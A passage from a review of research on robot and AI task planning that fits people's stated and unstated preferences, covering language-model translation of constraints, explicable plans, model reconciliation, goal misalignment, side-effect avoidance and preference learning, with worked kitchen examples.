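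4. A symbolic planner called OPTIC looks for a plan for each set.
5. A trained neural network reads each plan together with the user's comments and judges whether the plan follows them.
6. PlanCritic keeps the half of the population with the highest scores. It fills the other half by exchanging constraints between randomly chosen sets and altering the results.

The score of a plan P is the share of the comments f₁, …, f_n that it follows:

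R(P) = (1/n) Σ ν(P, f_i),

where ν is 1 if the network judges that the plan follows the comment and 0 otherwise. The search stops when a plan scores 100%, or after three generations.

To train the network, Burns and colleagues generated plans from known constraints and used VAL to find other constraints that each plan broke. A language model turned both sets of constraints into English, producing 22,250 examples of comments that a plan did or didn't follow. The network reached 75% accuracy on validation data.

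The final test used 277 comments, which a language model produced by rephrasing nine requests. The researchers had written the correct constraint for each request, so VAL could check whether the final plan satisfied it. PlanCritic succeeded on 132 comments (47.65%), while GPT-4's first translation alone succeeded on 90 (32.49%). In a second domain, scheduling satellite observations, the rates were 33.57% and 6.43%.

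In the disaster task, PlanCritic corrected 76 of the 187 cases that GPT-4 had got wrong, but broke 34 of the 90 that GPT-4 had got right. Most of those 34 came from one request, that all vessels be at the ship dock at the end. GPT-4's translation worked for 28 of the 30 versions of this request, and PlanCritic's for 3. For another request, that the scout reach the endpoint before the debris vessel moved, GPT-4's translation worked in 16 of 30 cases and PlanCritic's in all 30.

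Burns and colleagues found that the search often ran out of generations on the dock request, which needs at least three extra actions. The way PlanCritic starts may also contribute, because it alters GPT-4's translation in all 20 initial sets, even when that translation is correct.

The network's mistakes are a larger problem, because the search selects for them. Each test case had a single comment, so a plan scored either 0 or 100%, and the search ended as soon as the network accepted one. Suppose the network wrongly accepts a quarter of bad plans, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of 20 bad plans is then 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. Its errors are probably correlated, but a search through many candidates will still tend to find plans the network misjudges. Burns and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 100% for the request to remove all underwater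 debris.

PlanCritic may help less when the first translation is better. If it kept repairing 41% of wrong translations and spoiling 38% of right ones, it would help overall only if the language model translated correctly less than about 52% of the time. GPT-4 was well below that in this test, but a current model might not be. The intentions in the test also all came from the researchers' nine constraints, and no users judged the plans.

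### U-Define: letting the user choose what is strict

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for everyday planning in which users type their constraints in English and label each one hard or soft. In an earlier version, users set how strictly to enforce a constraint with a slider, but they found it difficult to choose a number. The two labels avoid this difficulty, which also arises when choosing weights in PDDL3.

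A small language model translates each hard constraint into LTL, and the system converts the result back into English. The user can accept this version or delete it and try different wording. GPT-4 then writes three plans in prose and converts each into a formal model. A program called a model checker examines every state in the model and lists the hard constraints that the plan breaks. GPT-4 also judges how well the plan meets the soft constraints, giving it one to five stars and explaining the rating.

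U-Define has no symbolic planner, so it enforces hard constraints only by checking plans against them. All three plans may break a hard constraint. The user then sees the plans with the fewest violations first and can ask for another attempt. The check can also be wrong, because a language model translates both the constraint and the plan and may make a mistake in either translation.

Lee and colleagues tested the first translation on 36 constraints from their user study and report 83.12% accuracy. This figure measures how closely the text of each formula resembled one the researchers had written, so it is a poor measure of whether the formula has the right meaning. One constraint required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking. The correct formula was F(cooking_active & snack_given), where F means "at some point", but the model wrote only F(snack_given). A plan that gives the cook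 a snack after dinner would satisfy that formula. Other differences in wording lowered the score without changing the meaning, although the checker can still give a wrong result if a name in the formula doesn't match the one in the plan.

Plan conversion scored 97.4% on the same kind of measure, for three plans with 55 steps in total. One error recorded dicing tomatoes as preparation instead of chopping. If the user had a rule about chopping, the checker would have applied it to a converted plan that left out that chopping.

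In the first user study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried the full system and versions with only soft constraints, only hard constraints or neither. They rated the full system significantly higher than the version with neither for usefulness, satisfaction and plan quality. They also found it more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard constraints, where each check took about three minutes and discouraged them from making small changes.

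The comparison with the soft-only version is the most relevant to formal verification because it shows what people gained from the hard constraints. Ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, although people needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full system. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ratings, but it is weak evidence that people prefer plans that pass a formal check.

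Nine participants were satisfied with how the hard constraints worked, but six were frustrated when the system misread one or missed a violation. Participants tolerated similar mistakes with soft constraints. One participant wondered how a plan that broke hard constraints could get five stars from the judge.

Six professionals then used U-Define for tasks from their own work, such as scheduling a building project. They mainly used hard constraints, many of which LTL could not express properly, including budgets and permits that take a month. They also had trouble remembering all their rules, some of which they followed without thinking. A university manager used "one year" to mean a nine-month academic year, but the system took it to mean twelve months.

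### How a wrong translation comes to light

All the designs leave something to judgment, but they differ in what a formal method guarantees and who could notice a mistake.

| Design | What is guaranteed | What is only judged | How an error can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the plan | Nothing without a validator | Whether the plan fits the request | Someone reads the plan, or it fails in use |
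| Language model writes PDDL for a planner | The plan obeys the PDDL | Whether the PDDL fits the request | The planner finds no plan, or someone reads the plan |
| PlanCritic | The plan obeys the final constraint set | Whether the plan fits the comments, by a neural network | The user reads the new plan |
| U-Define, hard constraints | The check is correct for the formal versions of the plan and the constraint | Whether those versions are accurate | The user reads the constraint in English, or spots a missed violation |
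| U-Define, soft constraints | Nothing | Whether the plan fits the preference, by GPT-4 | The user disagrees with the rating |

PlanCritic's guarantee is the least useful to the user because the final set of constraints may include a random one that nobody asked for. The network can accept a plan that follows this constraint as long as the plan also fits the comments.

Checking the plan against the original request can catch errors that a validator cannot. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote complete PDDL files from short task descriptions. A second call to the model then compared the resulting plan with the description, without access to the PDDL. In one task, this check could catch a plan that moved a ring from underneath another ring, which the faulty PDDL allowed.

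Laule and colleagues tested the plans in a simulator that the system could not access. With DeepSeek v4 Flash and the plan check, 95 of 106 tasks succeeded and nine produced a plan that failed in the simulator. Without the check, 73 succeeded and 28 produced a plan that failed. The benefit depended on the model: Gemma 4 31B often overlooked faults, and 31 of its plans failed even with the check. Like a validator, the simulator tested only whether a plan followed the rules and reached the goal.

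Reading the translation back to the user catches a different set of errors. It could have exposed the missing half of the snack rule, if the user noticed that the new sentence didn't mention cooking. But most users would accept the first translation of "keep the worktop tidy", which would read something like "When the robot finishes, there are no loose items on the worktop". They would see the problem only when the plan put the knife on the toaster. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that lets users add goals and preferences after seeing sample plans, which gives them a chance to notice such problems.

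Some misunderstandings go unnoticed when a constraint is translated back into words, because the person sees the same words they started with. If U-Define had read the manager's rule back as "one year", she would have had no reason to object. A schedule with dates would have shown her that the system was counting twelve months.

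## When the person expected or meant something else

Suppose the language model has translated the owner's words correctly, but the owner still objects when the robot leaves the knife on the counter. The drawer may be jammed without the owner knowing, in which case the plan is the best one available and the objection rests on a false belief. Or the drawer may work, and the owner wanted the knife put away but mentioned only the plate. In that case the objection is sound and the stated goal is incomplete.

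These situations look the same to the robot, but the owner needs correcting if the problem is a false belief, and the robot does if it is an incomplete goal.

### Doing what the person expects

A robot can avoid some objections by behaving as people expect. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, call a plan explicable if people can easily make sense of it. Their planner looks for the plan π that minimises

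cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_E),

where π_E is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far the two plans differ, and α sets how much that difference matters. If α is zero, this is ordinary optimal planning. As α grows, the robot accepts more cost in order to look normal.

Suppose the drawer is only stiff, so that opening it costs the robot 5 instead of the 1 the owner assumes. The owner has asked for the knife to be put away, and leaving it out adds a penalty of 4. The counter plan then scores 8 and the drawer plan 11, but the owner expects the drawer plan, thinking it scores 7. If dist counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, the counter plan is 3 away from the expected plan and scores 8 + 3α in total, while the drawer plan stays at 11. The robot will therefore choose the drawer plan whenever α is above 1. If the drawer is jammed, the robot can't choose that plan, because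 an explicable plan must still be executable.

The robot also has to know what the person expects. Zhang and colleagues have a person watch a plan and label each action with the task it seems to serve, leaving the action blank if it makes no sense. A statistical model learns to predict these labels, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. The planner uses the model's predictions to guide its search.

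Researchers also measure predictability, or how easily an observer can guess what comes next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a predictable plan as one whose early actions leave the observer with few possible continuations. In simulated rover problems, aiming for predictability made plans slightly longer. The researchers report an increase of about 10%, but the averages they list give 6.5%.

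Thirteen participants watched videos of a physical robot building towers from blocks that looked identical, though some were heavy and took more effort to lift. The researchers chose eight problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd. In one, that plan stacked two light blocks on a heavy one, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block. Participants could make sense of 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the explicable plans. They rated how comprehensible the plans were, giving the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 and the explicable plans 9.65.

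These ratings are not evidence that people would choose the explicable plans. Nobody told the participants which blocks were heavy, so they could not see how the other plans saved effort. Labels on the heavy blocks might have made those plans just as comprehensible.

### Correcting what the person believes

Putting labels on the blocks would be an example of the other approach, which keeps the plan and corrects the belief. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two models of the same task. One is the robot's, and the other is the person's idea of the robot's. Each consists of small statements about the initial facts, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. An explanation is a set of changes, E, that brings the person's model closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan π is optimal in the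 corrected model, M̂. The smallest complete explanation solves

minimise |E|, subject to C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂),

where C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model and C\*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in it.

In the jammed-drawer case, the counter plan scores 8, but the owner believes a drawer plan would score 7. The single statement "the drawer is jammed" removes the drawer plan from the owner's model and makes the counter plan optimal. The owner may have other mistaken beliefs about the robot, such as how it carries plates, but the explanation leaves them out because they don't affect this choice.

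Chakraborti and colleagues find the smallest explanation with A\* search over models instead of states. The search starts from the person's model, makes one correction at a time and stops when the plan is optimal in the corrected model.

The smallest explanation of a plan can fail once the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will think the robot tucks its arm for no reason. The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because it contains no separate action for lowering the torso. To prevent this, the robot would have to add that tucking the arm lowers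 the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can make the plan look wrong again. Monotonic explanations can be longer, so the robot has to weigh keeping an explanation short against making sure it still works as the person learns more.

The method assumes that the robot has the person's model in PDDL and that the person plans as well as the planner does. Even with the right facts, few owners could confirm that the counter plan is optimal. Several explanations may also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, though the theory treats them as equivalent.

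### When to change the plan and when to explain it

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their planner chooses a plan and an explanation together, minimising

|E| + λ · (C(π) − C\*),

where C(π) − C\* is the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's best one. The plan must be executable, and it must be optimal in the person's model after the explanation.

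With the stiff drawer, the robot can leave the knife on the counter and tell the owner that the drawer is hard to open. That takes one correction and adds nothing else, for a total of 1. Or it can put the knife in the drawer and say nothing, for a total of 3λ. Explaining is better if λ is above one third. Someone has to choose λ, which, like the weights in PDDL3, puts things with no common unit on one scale, in this case robot actions and statements to a person.

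Some situations clearly favour either following the expected plan or explaining a different one. A rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building may have little bandwidth for explanations, so it should do what its supervisor expects where it can. If the expected plan has serious drawbacks because the supervisor doesn't know about a safety constraint, the robot should explain. A robot can also combine the two. After a software update gives it new abilities, it could reveal a few at a time and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming the people around it.

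The formula covers one task at a time, so it understates the case for explaining. The owner needs to hear about the drawer only once, but the extra cost of 3 recurs every time the robot struggles with it. An owner who never hears about the drawer also won't know to get it repaired. On the other hand, the formula counts each correction as 1 no matter how hard it is to understand, so "The drawer is stiff" counts as much as a subtle rule about the robot's gripper.

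### When the stated goal leaves something out

Zhang and colleagues illustrate unexpected behaviour with a robot that darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs. This might be the robot's easiest plan if it has trouble moving and struggles to reach the blinds or the switch. But people who learn about that trouble will still object, because they don't want their light bulbs broken, whatever they believe about the robot.

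Model reconciliation does not by itself distinguish this kind of objection from a false belief. The models include goals, so an explanation can "correct" a difference in goals. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences could also count as part of the model. If the owner complains about the toaster plan, the robot could truthfully answer that its goal doesn't include anything about toasters. That makes the plan optimal in the corrected model but gives the owner no reason to accept it. The owner is the authority on what they want, even though the robot may know more about the drawer. Chakraborti and colleagues' paper on model reconciliation does allow the person to reply by asking for a change to the robot's model.

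This suggests that the robot can tell the cases apart by stating the relevant fact and checking whether the owner still objects. An owner who hears that the drawer is jammed may accept the plan that uses the counter. If the owner still objects, the goal is probably missing something.

Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan formally define such a gap in *Goal Alignment*. A stated goal G^H is misaligned with the true goal G\* if the robot could, from the actual initial state, execute a sequence of actions that makes every fact in G^H true but not every fact in G\*. In the kitchen, the counter plan puts the plate on the table but leaves the knife out of the drawer, so the goal is misaligned. One such plan is enough to make a goal misaligned, even if the planner would never return it.

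By this definition, almost every everyday goal is misaligned. Suppose the owner adds the knife to the stated goal and also wants the fridge closed at the end, but doesn't say so because it seems obvious. The robot could open the fridge, leave it open and then do everything the owner asked. The goal is therefore still misaligned, even though no optimal plan would include opening the fridge. An aligned goal must rule out every failure that the robot could cause or leave in place. New abilities make this harder, because they can add ways to miss the true goal but cannot remove any.

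The definition is a good reason to assume that stated goals are incomplete, but an owner can't use it to work out which omissions are likely to matter. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a more selective definition for robots that maximise a reward. It calls the reward misspecified if at least one optimal way of behaving fails to meet the person's expectations. For the original request for the plate, this definition doesn't count the omission about the fridge, but it does count the one about the knife, because neither optimal plan puts the knife in the drawer. It also counts an unstated wish to keep the toaster clear, because one of the two optimal plans uses the toaster. But it offers less protection with a satisficing planner, which may return a plan that isn't optimal.

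Mechergui and Sreedharan also point out that people don't mention events they believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. False beliefs can distort what people do state, too. In one of their examples, a robot can press either of two switches, and only one leads to a safe state. A supervisor who has confused the switches will reward the robot for pressing the wrong one. The error in the instruction comes from the supervisor's false belief, so correcting the belief also corrects the instruction.

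### Penalising changes nobody asked for

The planner can treat every change beyond the request as undesirable without needing more information from the owner, because a request about a plate gives the robot no reason to change anything else. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define a side effect as a fact that differs between the start and end of the plan when the goal doesn't require the difference. They look for the valid plan with the fewest side effects.

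To do this, they use Keyder and Geffner's method for soft goals. Each fact outside the goal gets a soft goal of ending as it began, with a penalty of 1 if it doesn't. Ordinary actions carry no penalty, so the planner will add any number of extra actions to avoid one side effect. The method resembles Weld and Etzioni's *restore* rule but applies to every fact in the model, so nobody has to list the facts that matter.

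In the kitchen, the method produces a strange plan. The robot starts with the knife in its gripper, so the plan with the fewest side effects is to put the knife down, take the plate to the table, return to the counter and pick the knife up again. The only remaining side effect, which is unavoidable, is that the plate is no longer on the counter. Because the method compares only the first and last states, it also doesn't penalize resting the knife on the toaster in the meantime.

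Suppose the owner adds that the gripper must be empty at the end. The table counts the side effects of three plans, ignoring the robot's position. Each lower row adds one fact to the model in the first row.

| Facts in the model | Knife on toaster | Knife on counter | Knife in drawer, drawer closed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each object is, and whether the drawer is open | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Also "the toaster is clear" (true at the start) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
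| Also "a child can reach the knife" (false at the start) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Also "there are loose items on the counter" (true at the start) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With the basic model, all three plans tie. In each, the plate has left the counter, and the knife has left the gripper and is somewhere new. A fact about the toaster rules out the toaster plan, and a fact about children favours the drawer. A fact about loose items favours leaving the knife on the counter, because a tidy counter would be a change nobody asked for.

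The result therefore depends on which facts an engineer happened to include. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and that the model must be detailed enough to represent the relevant difference, such as whether a vase is broken. Engineers usually write planning models for particular tasks and leave such facts out, but Klassen and colleagues expect models learned from data to contain more of them. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider some incompleteness inevitable.

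Klassen and colleagues also propose counting only the changes that interfere with someone else. A plan can make another person's goal unreachable, or leave it reachable but block the way that person would have pursued it. A knife on the toaster blocks the owner's usual plan of simply putting the bread in, though the owner can still make toast by moving the knife. A planner that protects this usual plan will keep the toaster clear without a rule about toasters, but someone still has to list the goals and plans to protect.

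In their experiments, protecting plans directly worked much better than minimising changes. In one test, a robot truck leaked oil wherever it drove, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Minimising changed facts reduced the side effects from 17 to 13 but left all three of the animals' plans blocked. Protecting the plans left only one blocked. Across the ten distinct problems, which had 52 plans to protect, an ordinary planner blocked 40, minimising changes blocked 33 and protecting plans blocked 11. In one problem, minimising changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. These were small demonstrations, and every method took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

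### Working out what to ask

The robot could also ask the owner what is missing. *Goal Alignment* explains why asking "Is that all you want?" is likely to fail. Someone who asks for tea wouldn't think to add that it should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. But they could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea without water. So the robot has to ask about specific facts, and it is hard to choose which ones.

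Mechergui and Sreedharan's method in that paper starts from a plan that the person suggests. Suppose the owner tells the robot to open the drawer, put the knife in, pick up the plate and take it to the table. The robot can't, because it needs an empty gripper to open the drawer. But it can work out how the owner expected things to end, with the plate on the table, the knife in the drawer, the drawer open, the gripper empty and the robot at the table. If the owner's plan would have satisfied them, these facts must include everything they want. The robot's seven-action drawer plan achieves all of them, so it doesn't need to ask. But if the owner just forgot to mention closing the drawer, the robot will leave it open.

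If the robot can't achieve the whole expected state, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with the questions most likely to settle whether a suitable plan exists. If a drawer is jammed, for example, it would ask whether the knife has to be in the drawer. If the owner says yes, the robot reports that no suitable plan exists. If the owner says no, it may still have to ask whether they want the drawer open, which would confuse most owners.

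The researchers tested this on 25 competition problems, with a program answering the questions. In 13 of them, the robot needed no questions. In the other 12, it asked between 2.6 and 29.3 questions on average. Asking 29 questions would be far too many for most household tasks. Like model reconciliation, the method assumes the robot knows what the person believes about it.

### Whether language models ask, and whether it helps

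A language model might choose better questions, since it has some information about what people usually care about. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this with 500 generated problems, 100 in each of five domains. In each problem, a simulated person had two to six goal facts in mind, and the robot's version of the problem lacked at least one of them. The person also had two to four false beliefs about the initial state. A symbolic planner produced the plan this person would expect, which worked only if those beliefs were true.

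The language models received this plan, the action definitions and both versions of the initial state, but only the robot's incomplete goals. They had to list everything the person wanted. The main results are for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, which are fairly small open models. Many runs with two other models, Mistral and Llama, did not finish.

No model asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about their behavior in ordinary use, because the models were told to infer the goals and mark a final answer. The best result among the main models was Qwen's on Rovers, where it found 75% of the hidden goal facts and listed the goals with nothing missing or extra for 52% of the problems. On Satellite, it found 55% of the hidden facts but got only 12% of the lists completely right.

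In a second experiment, the researchers told each model to write questions first. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the person. It saw the true goals and answered all the questions at once, and then the model that wrote them listed the goals. The table compares results without and with questions. The final request was worded the same way in both cases.

| Domain | Gemma, hidden facts found | Gemma, lists fully correct | Qwen, hidden facts found | Qwen, lists fully correct |
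|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |

Questions helped Gemma find more hidden facts in every domain, with a large gain on Blocksworld. Qwen improved only on Blocksworld and did worse in the other domains. With a different wording of the request, Gemma's score for hidden facts on Blocksworld rose from 28% to 69%. Qwen gained between 1 and 10 percentage points in four domains but fell from 69% to 66% on Rovers. Some runs timed out, so the percentages don't always cover exactly the same problems.

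The results were poor partly because the models added goals the person didn't have. With the wording used in the table, about 11% of Qwen's lists had at least one extra goal without questions, and about 36% did with them. In a kitchen, an extra goal would make the robot do something nobody wanted.

Another problem is that DeepSeek, which simulated the person, sometimes told the model every goal, leaving nothing to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's file listed every goal. Real people would make different mistakes. DeepSeek could answer "What are your goals?" because it had a list of them, but an owner who has forgotten to mention the knife may forget it again. The experiment therefore can't show whether a question would remind someone of an unstated wish. Some of the models' questions might, such as one about whether the person wanted an image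 of a certain target, since the plan included calibrating a camera for it.

The plans were also unusually informative because they came from an optimal planner, so every action served some goal, at least in the simulated person's model. A real owner's plan might include a detour or a habit that serves no goal.

A robot could choose its questions from the changes its own plan would make. In the counter plan, the knife's new place is the change worth raising. "Is it all right to leave the knife on the counter?" is easy to answer, even for an owner who had not thought about it. This works only if the model has a fact for whatever the owner would mind. The robot also needs to remember the answer, or it will ask the same question the next time it fetches a plate.

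## Learning what one particular person prefers

When an owner tells the robot where the knife goes, the robot learns only that household's preference. The people next door may want something else, and a language model can't infer what a particular household prefers from the general habits it has learned from text. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The table shows where two of them put the same ten kitchen objects.

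| Object | One participant | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Fridge | Bowl on the kitchen island |
| Bananas | Fridge | Bowl on the kitchen island |
| Potatoes | Fridge | Lower cabinet |
| Crackers | Kitchen island | Countertop |
| Shopping bags | Metal rack | Lower cabinet |
| Tea towel | Lower cabinet | Oven handle |
| Cutlery | Drawers | Drawers |
| Kettle | Countertop | Countertop |
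| Spice jar | Upper cupboards | Upper cupboards |
| Surface cleaner | Lower cabinet | Lower cabinet |

They agreed on four objects out of ten. Both kitchens are sensible, but a planner that put the apples where most people keep them would be wrong for one of the two people. Across all pairs of participants, the average overlap was the equivalent of agreeing on about five of ten objects in the kitchen and three or four in the living room.

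### Evidence about one person

In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that stated preferences are often very informative but sparse, so many systems infer preferences from behaviour instead.

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of what the person has done before, since it requires no extra effort from them. Corrections take some effort but are more specific. If a robot puts a knife on the counter and the owner moves it to the drawer, the robot learns that the drawer was better than the counter, though a third place might be better still.

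The robot can also ask the person to compare two plans. Suppose each plan has a positive score s, and the person chooses plan A over plan B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If an owner picks the drawer plan over the counter plan in three comparisons out of four, the best estimate is that the drawer plan's score is three times as high. A program called a reward model can learn to predict these scores from a plan's features, and then score plans the owner has never seen. A planner can search for the plan that the reward model scores highest.

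The formula allows for some inconsistency, but real people may be inconsistent in other ways. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider it unrealistic to test such methods on simulated people who always choose correctly, so those in *B-Pref* have a range of irrational tendencies.

A robot can also learn preferences by asking the user directly. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* divides preferences into types, such as how to leave a cupboard after using it, and assumes that each user has exactly one preference of each type. The robot questions the user repeatedly and passes what it learns to a PDDL planner as soft constraints. All types carry the same fixed weight, so the robot doesn't learn how strongly the user holds each preference.

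### Habits can reflect what was possible

Suppose the kitchen drawer has been jammed for months, so the owner leaves the knife on the counter. A robot that copies this habit will keep leaving the knife out after someone repairs the drawer.

*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) identifies this problem and proposes a correction. One example is a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but usually walks. Another is a person who has to work on weekdays. A program that counted days would rank working above whatever this person does at the weekend, because they work five days out of seven.

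Their correction takes into account the alternatives available each time. Suppose a traveller could choose between plane and train on four trips and between train and bike on six others.

| | Plane | Train | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with plane and train available | 3 | 1 | – |
| Trips with train and bike available | – | 5 | 1 |
| Simple count | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrected count | 15 | 5 | 1 |

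The simple count ranks the train as the traveller's favourite, but the train was available on every trip and the plane on only four, three of which the traveller took by plane. To correct for this difference in availability, the method multiplies the first row by five, so that the train has the same count in both rows, and then combines the rows, which puts the plane well ahead.

This works if the person chooses as in the comparison formula, extended to any number of options. Let U(a) be the probability that the person would choose plan a if everything were possible, and let F be the set of plans that are feasible on a given occasion. Then

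P(a | F) = U(a) / Σ U(b), summing over all plans b in F.

The sum is the same for every plan in F, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The ratio of plane to train is therefore the same whatever else is available, and we can multiply these ratios. If the traveller prefers plane to train by 3 to 1 and train to bike by 5 to 1, they prefer plane to bike by 15 to 1, even though they never chose between those two.

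Chained estimates are fragile when there is little data. If the traveller had taken the train twice instead of once on the four trips where they could have flown, the ratio of plane to bike would be 5 instead of 15. And if two sets of options have nothing in common, even indirectly, the method can't compare them.

The method also requires knowing which alternatives were feasible. Li and colleagues suggest using an automated planner to generate them. They assume that what people want doesn't depend on what they can have, but mention Aesop's fable of the fox and the sour grapes as a possible exception. Similarly, an owner who has long lived with a jammed drawer may come to like having the knife on the counter.

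The learned preferences form a hierarchical task network like the one HTNPlan-P uses, with a probability for each way of doing a task, such as 80% for going by train and 20% for going by bus. The program builds the network by finding actions that often occur together. In general, it cannot learn conditional preferences, such as preferring trains to planes only in Europe.

The tests used simulated users, which chose plans according to preferences that the researchers had written or generated at random. The less a simulated user liked a plan, the more often it was available. The learner had to pick which of two plans the user preferred, gaining a point for a correct answer and losing one for a wrong answer. On a delivery problem it averaged 0.34 points per question without the correction and 0.85 with it. On a mining problem it averaged 0.61 and 0.71. For users with randomly generated preferences,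 the uncorrected learner did slightly worse than guessing, because it predicted what the users did most often, which was rarely what they wanted. The tests show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, under conditions chosen to make it matter, but not how well real people fit those assumptions.

### Offering a choice of plans

A planner that offers several plans doesn't have to reconstruct what else the person could have chosen, because it has the full list. The difficulty is deciding which few plans to offer. Nguyen, Do and colleagues studied this problem both when the planner has no information about the person's preferences and when it has partial information.

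When the planner knows nothing about the person's preferences, *Planning with Partial Preference Models* proposes offering plans that differ as much as possible. Very different plans are less likely to be equally good or bad for the person, so a varied set is more likely to contain one they like. To measure how much plans differ, the planner can compare their actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links, which record how one action makes another possible. Comparing actions is simplest because it requires no information about the problem.

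For example, the distance between two plans could be the share of their actions that they don't have in common:

d(A, B) = 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan).

The counter plan and the toaster plan share three actions out of five, so the distance between them is 0.4. The distance is 0.43 between the counter and drawer plans, and 0.63 between the toaster and drawer plans. If the planner can offer only two plans and uses this measure to pick them, it will offer the toaster and drawer plans and leave out the counter plan, which many owners would choose. Offering varied plans helps when the planner doesn't know what someone wants, but including a strange plan also increases variety.

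Partial knowledge helps. People often know which qualities of a plan matter to them but not how to trade one against another. Suppose the planner knows that the owner cares about the robot's actions, r, and about the actions the owner must later do to put the knife in the drawer, h. The cost of a plan to the owner is

(1 − w) · r + w · h,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the planner doesn't know.

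| Plan | r | h | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife on the toaster | 4 | 3 | 4 − w |
| Knife on the counter | 4 | 3 | 4 − w |
| Knife in the drawer | 7 | 0 | 7 − 7w |

The counter plan is better than the drawer plan if w is below 0.5, and the drawer plan is better if w is above it. To evaluate a whole set of plans, the planner can use a measure called *integrated convex preference*. For each possible w, it takes the cost of the best plan in the set, then averages these costs according to how likely each w is:

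ICP(S) = ∫ f(w) · min cost(p, w) dw, with the minimum over the plans p in the set S,

where f(w) is the probability density of w. If all weights are equally likely, a set with only the counter plan scores 3.5, and so does a set with only the drawer plan. A set with both scores 2.75, which is better because lower costs are better. Adding the toaster plan leaves the score at 2.75, so the planner has no reason to include it. It also has no reason to favour the counter over the toaster, because r and h are the same for both. The owner's objection to the toaster concerns something that isn't on the list of qualities.

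Nguyen and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of offering every plan that no other plan beats on all the qualities, because there may be too many such plans.

The owner's choice also provides information for next time. If they pick the drawer plan over the counter plan, w is probably above 0.5. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* suggests that a planner with no particular knowledge of the weights could start by treating all their possible values as equally likely, then improve its estimate as it interacts with the user.

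### A planner with personal weights

Fashae and colleagues obtained the weights from a questionnaire. They expected people to arrange a room based on four considerations: where an object fits in the space, how often they use it, which objects belong together, and where most people would expect to find it. The 63 participants arranged each room twice, once from scratch and once by changing an existing arrangement. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine."

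Participants who gave more importance to space, habit or grouping in a task were also more satisfied with the result. For common sense, the fourth consideration, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest two reasons. The more convincing one is that common sense rules out the absurd places, and people then choose among the rest for other reasons. If so, a planner that knows only what most people expect could avoid bad arrangements but not choose between good ones. The researchers also suggest that common sense overlaps with the other three considerations, but they tested each consideration in a separate model, where overlap wouldn't weaken the link.

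The planner combines the four considerations in a reward function,

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X),

where X is an arrangement, each f scores it on one consideration, and the weights come from the participant's own answers. GPT-4 provided the common-sense scores. Usual locations, frequency of use and similar quantities came from the arrangements that participants had made from scratch.

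The planner then looks for the feasible arrangement with the highest reward. An arrangement is feasible if every object appears exactly once, lies on a suitable surface and doesn't overlap another object. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, places one object at a time. It tries many ways of completing the arrangement and spends more time on placements that have led to high rewards. Because it only considers feasible placements, a strong preference can't lead it to put two objects in the same spot.

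Fashae and colleagues tested the planner on four participants, chosen because their weights differed. They compared each plan with the participant's own second arrangement, and 40% to 90% of the objects were in the same place. They didn't test the planner with average weights, so these scores don't show whether the personal weights helped. But they published every placement, so readers can compare each plan with the choices of the other participant in the same room.

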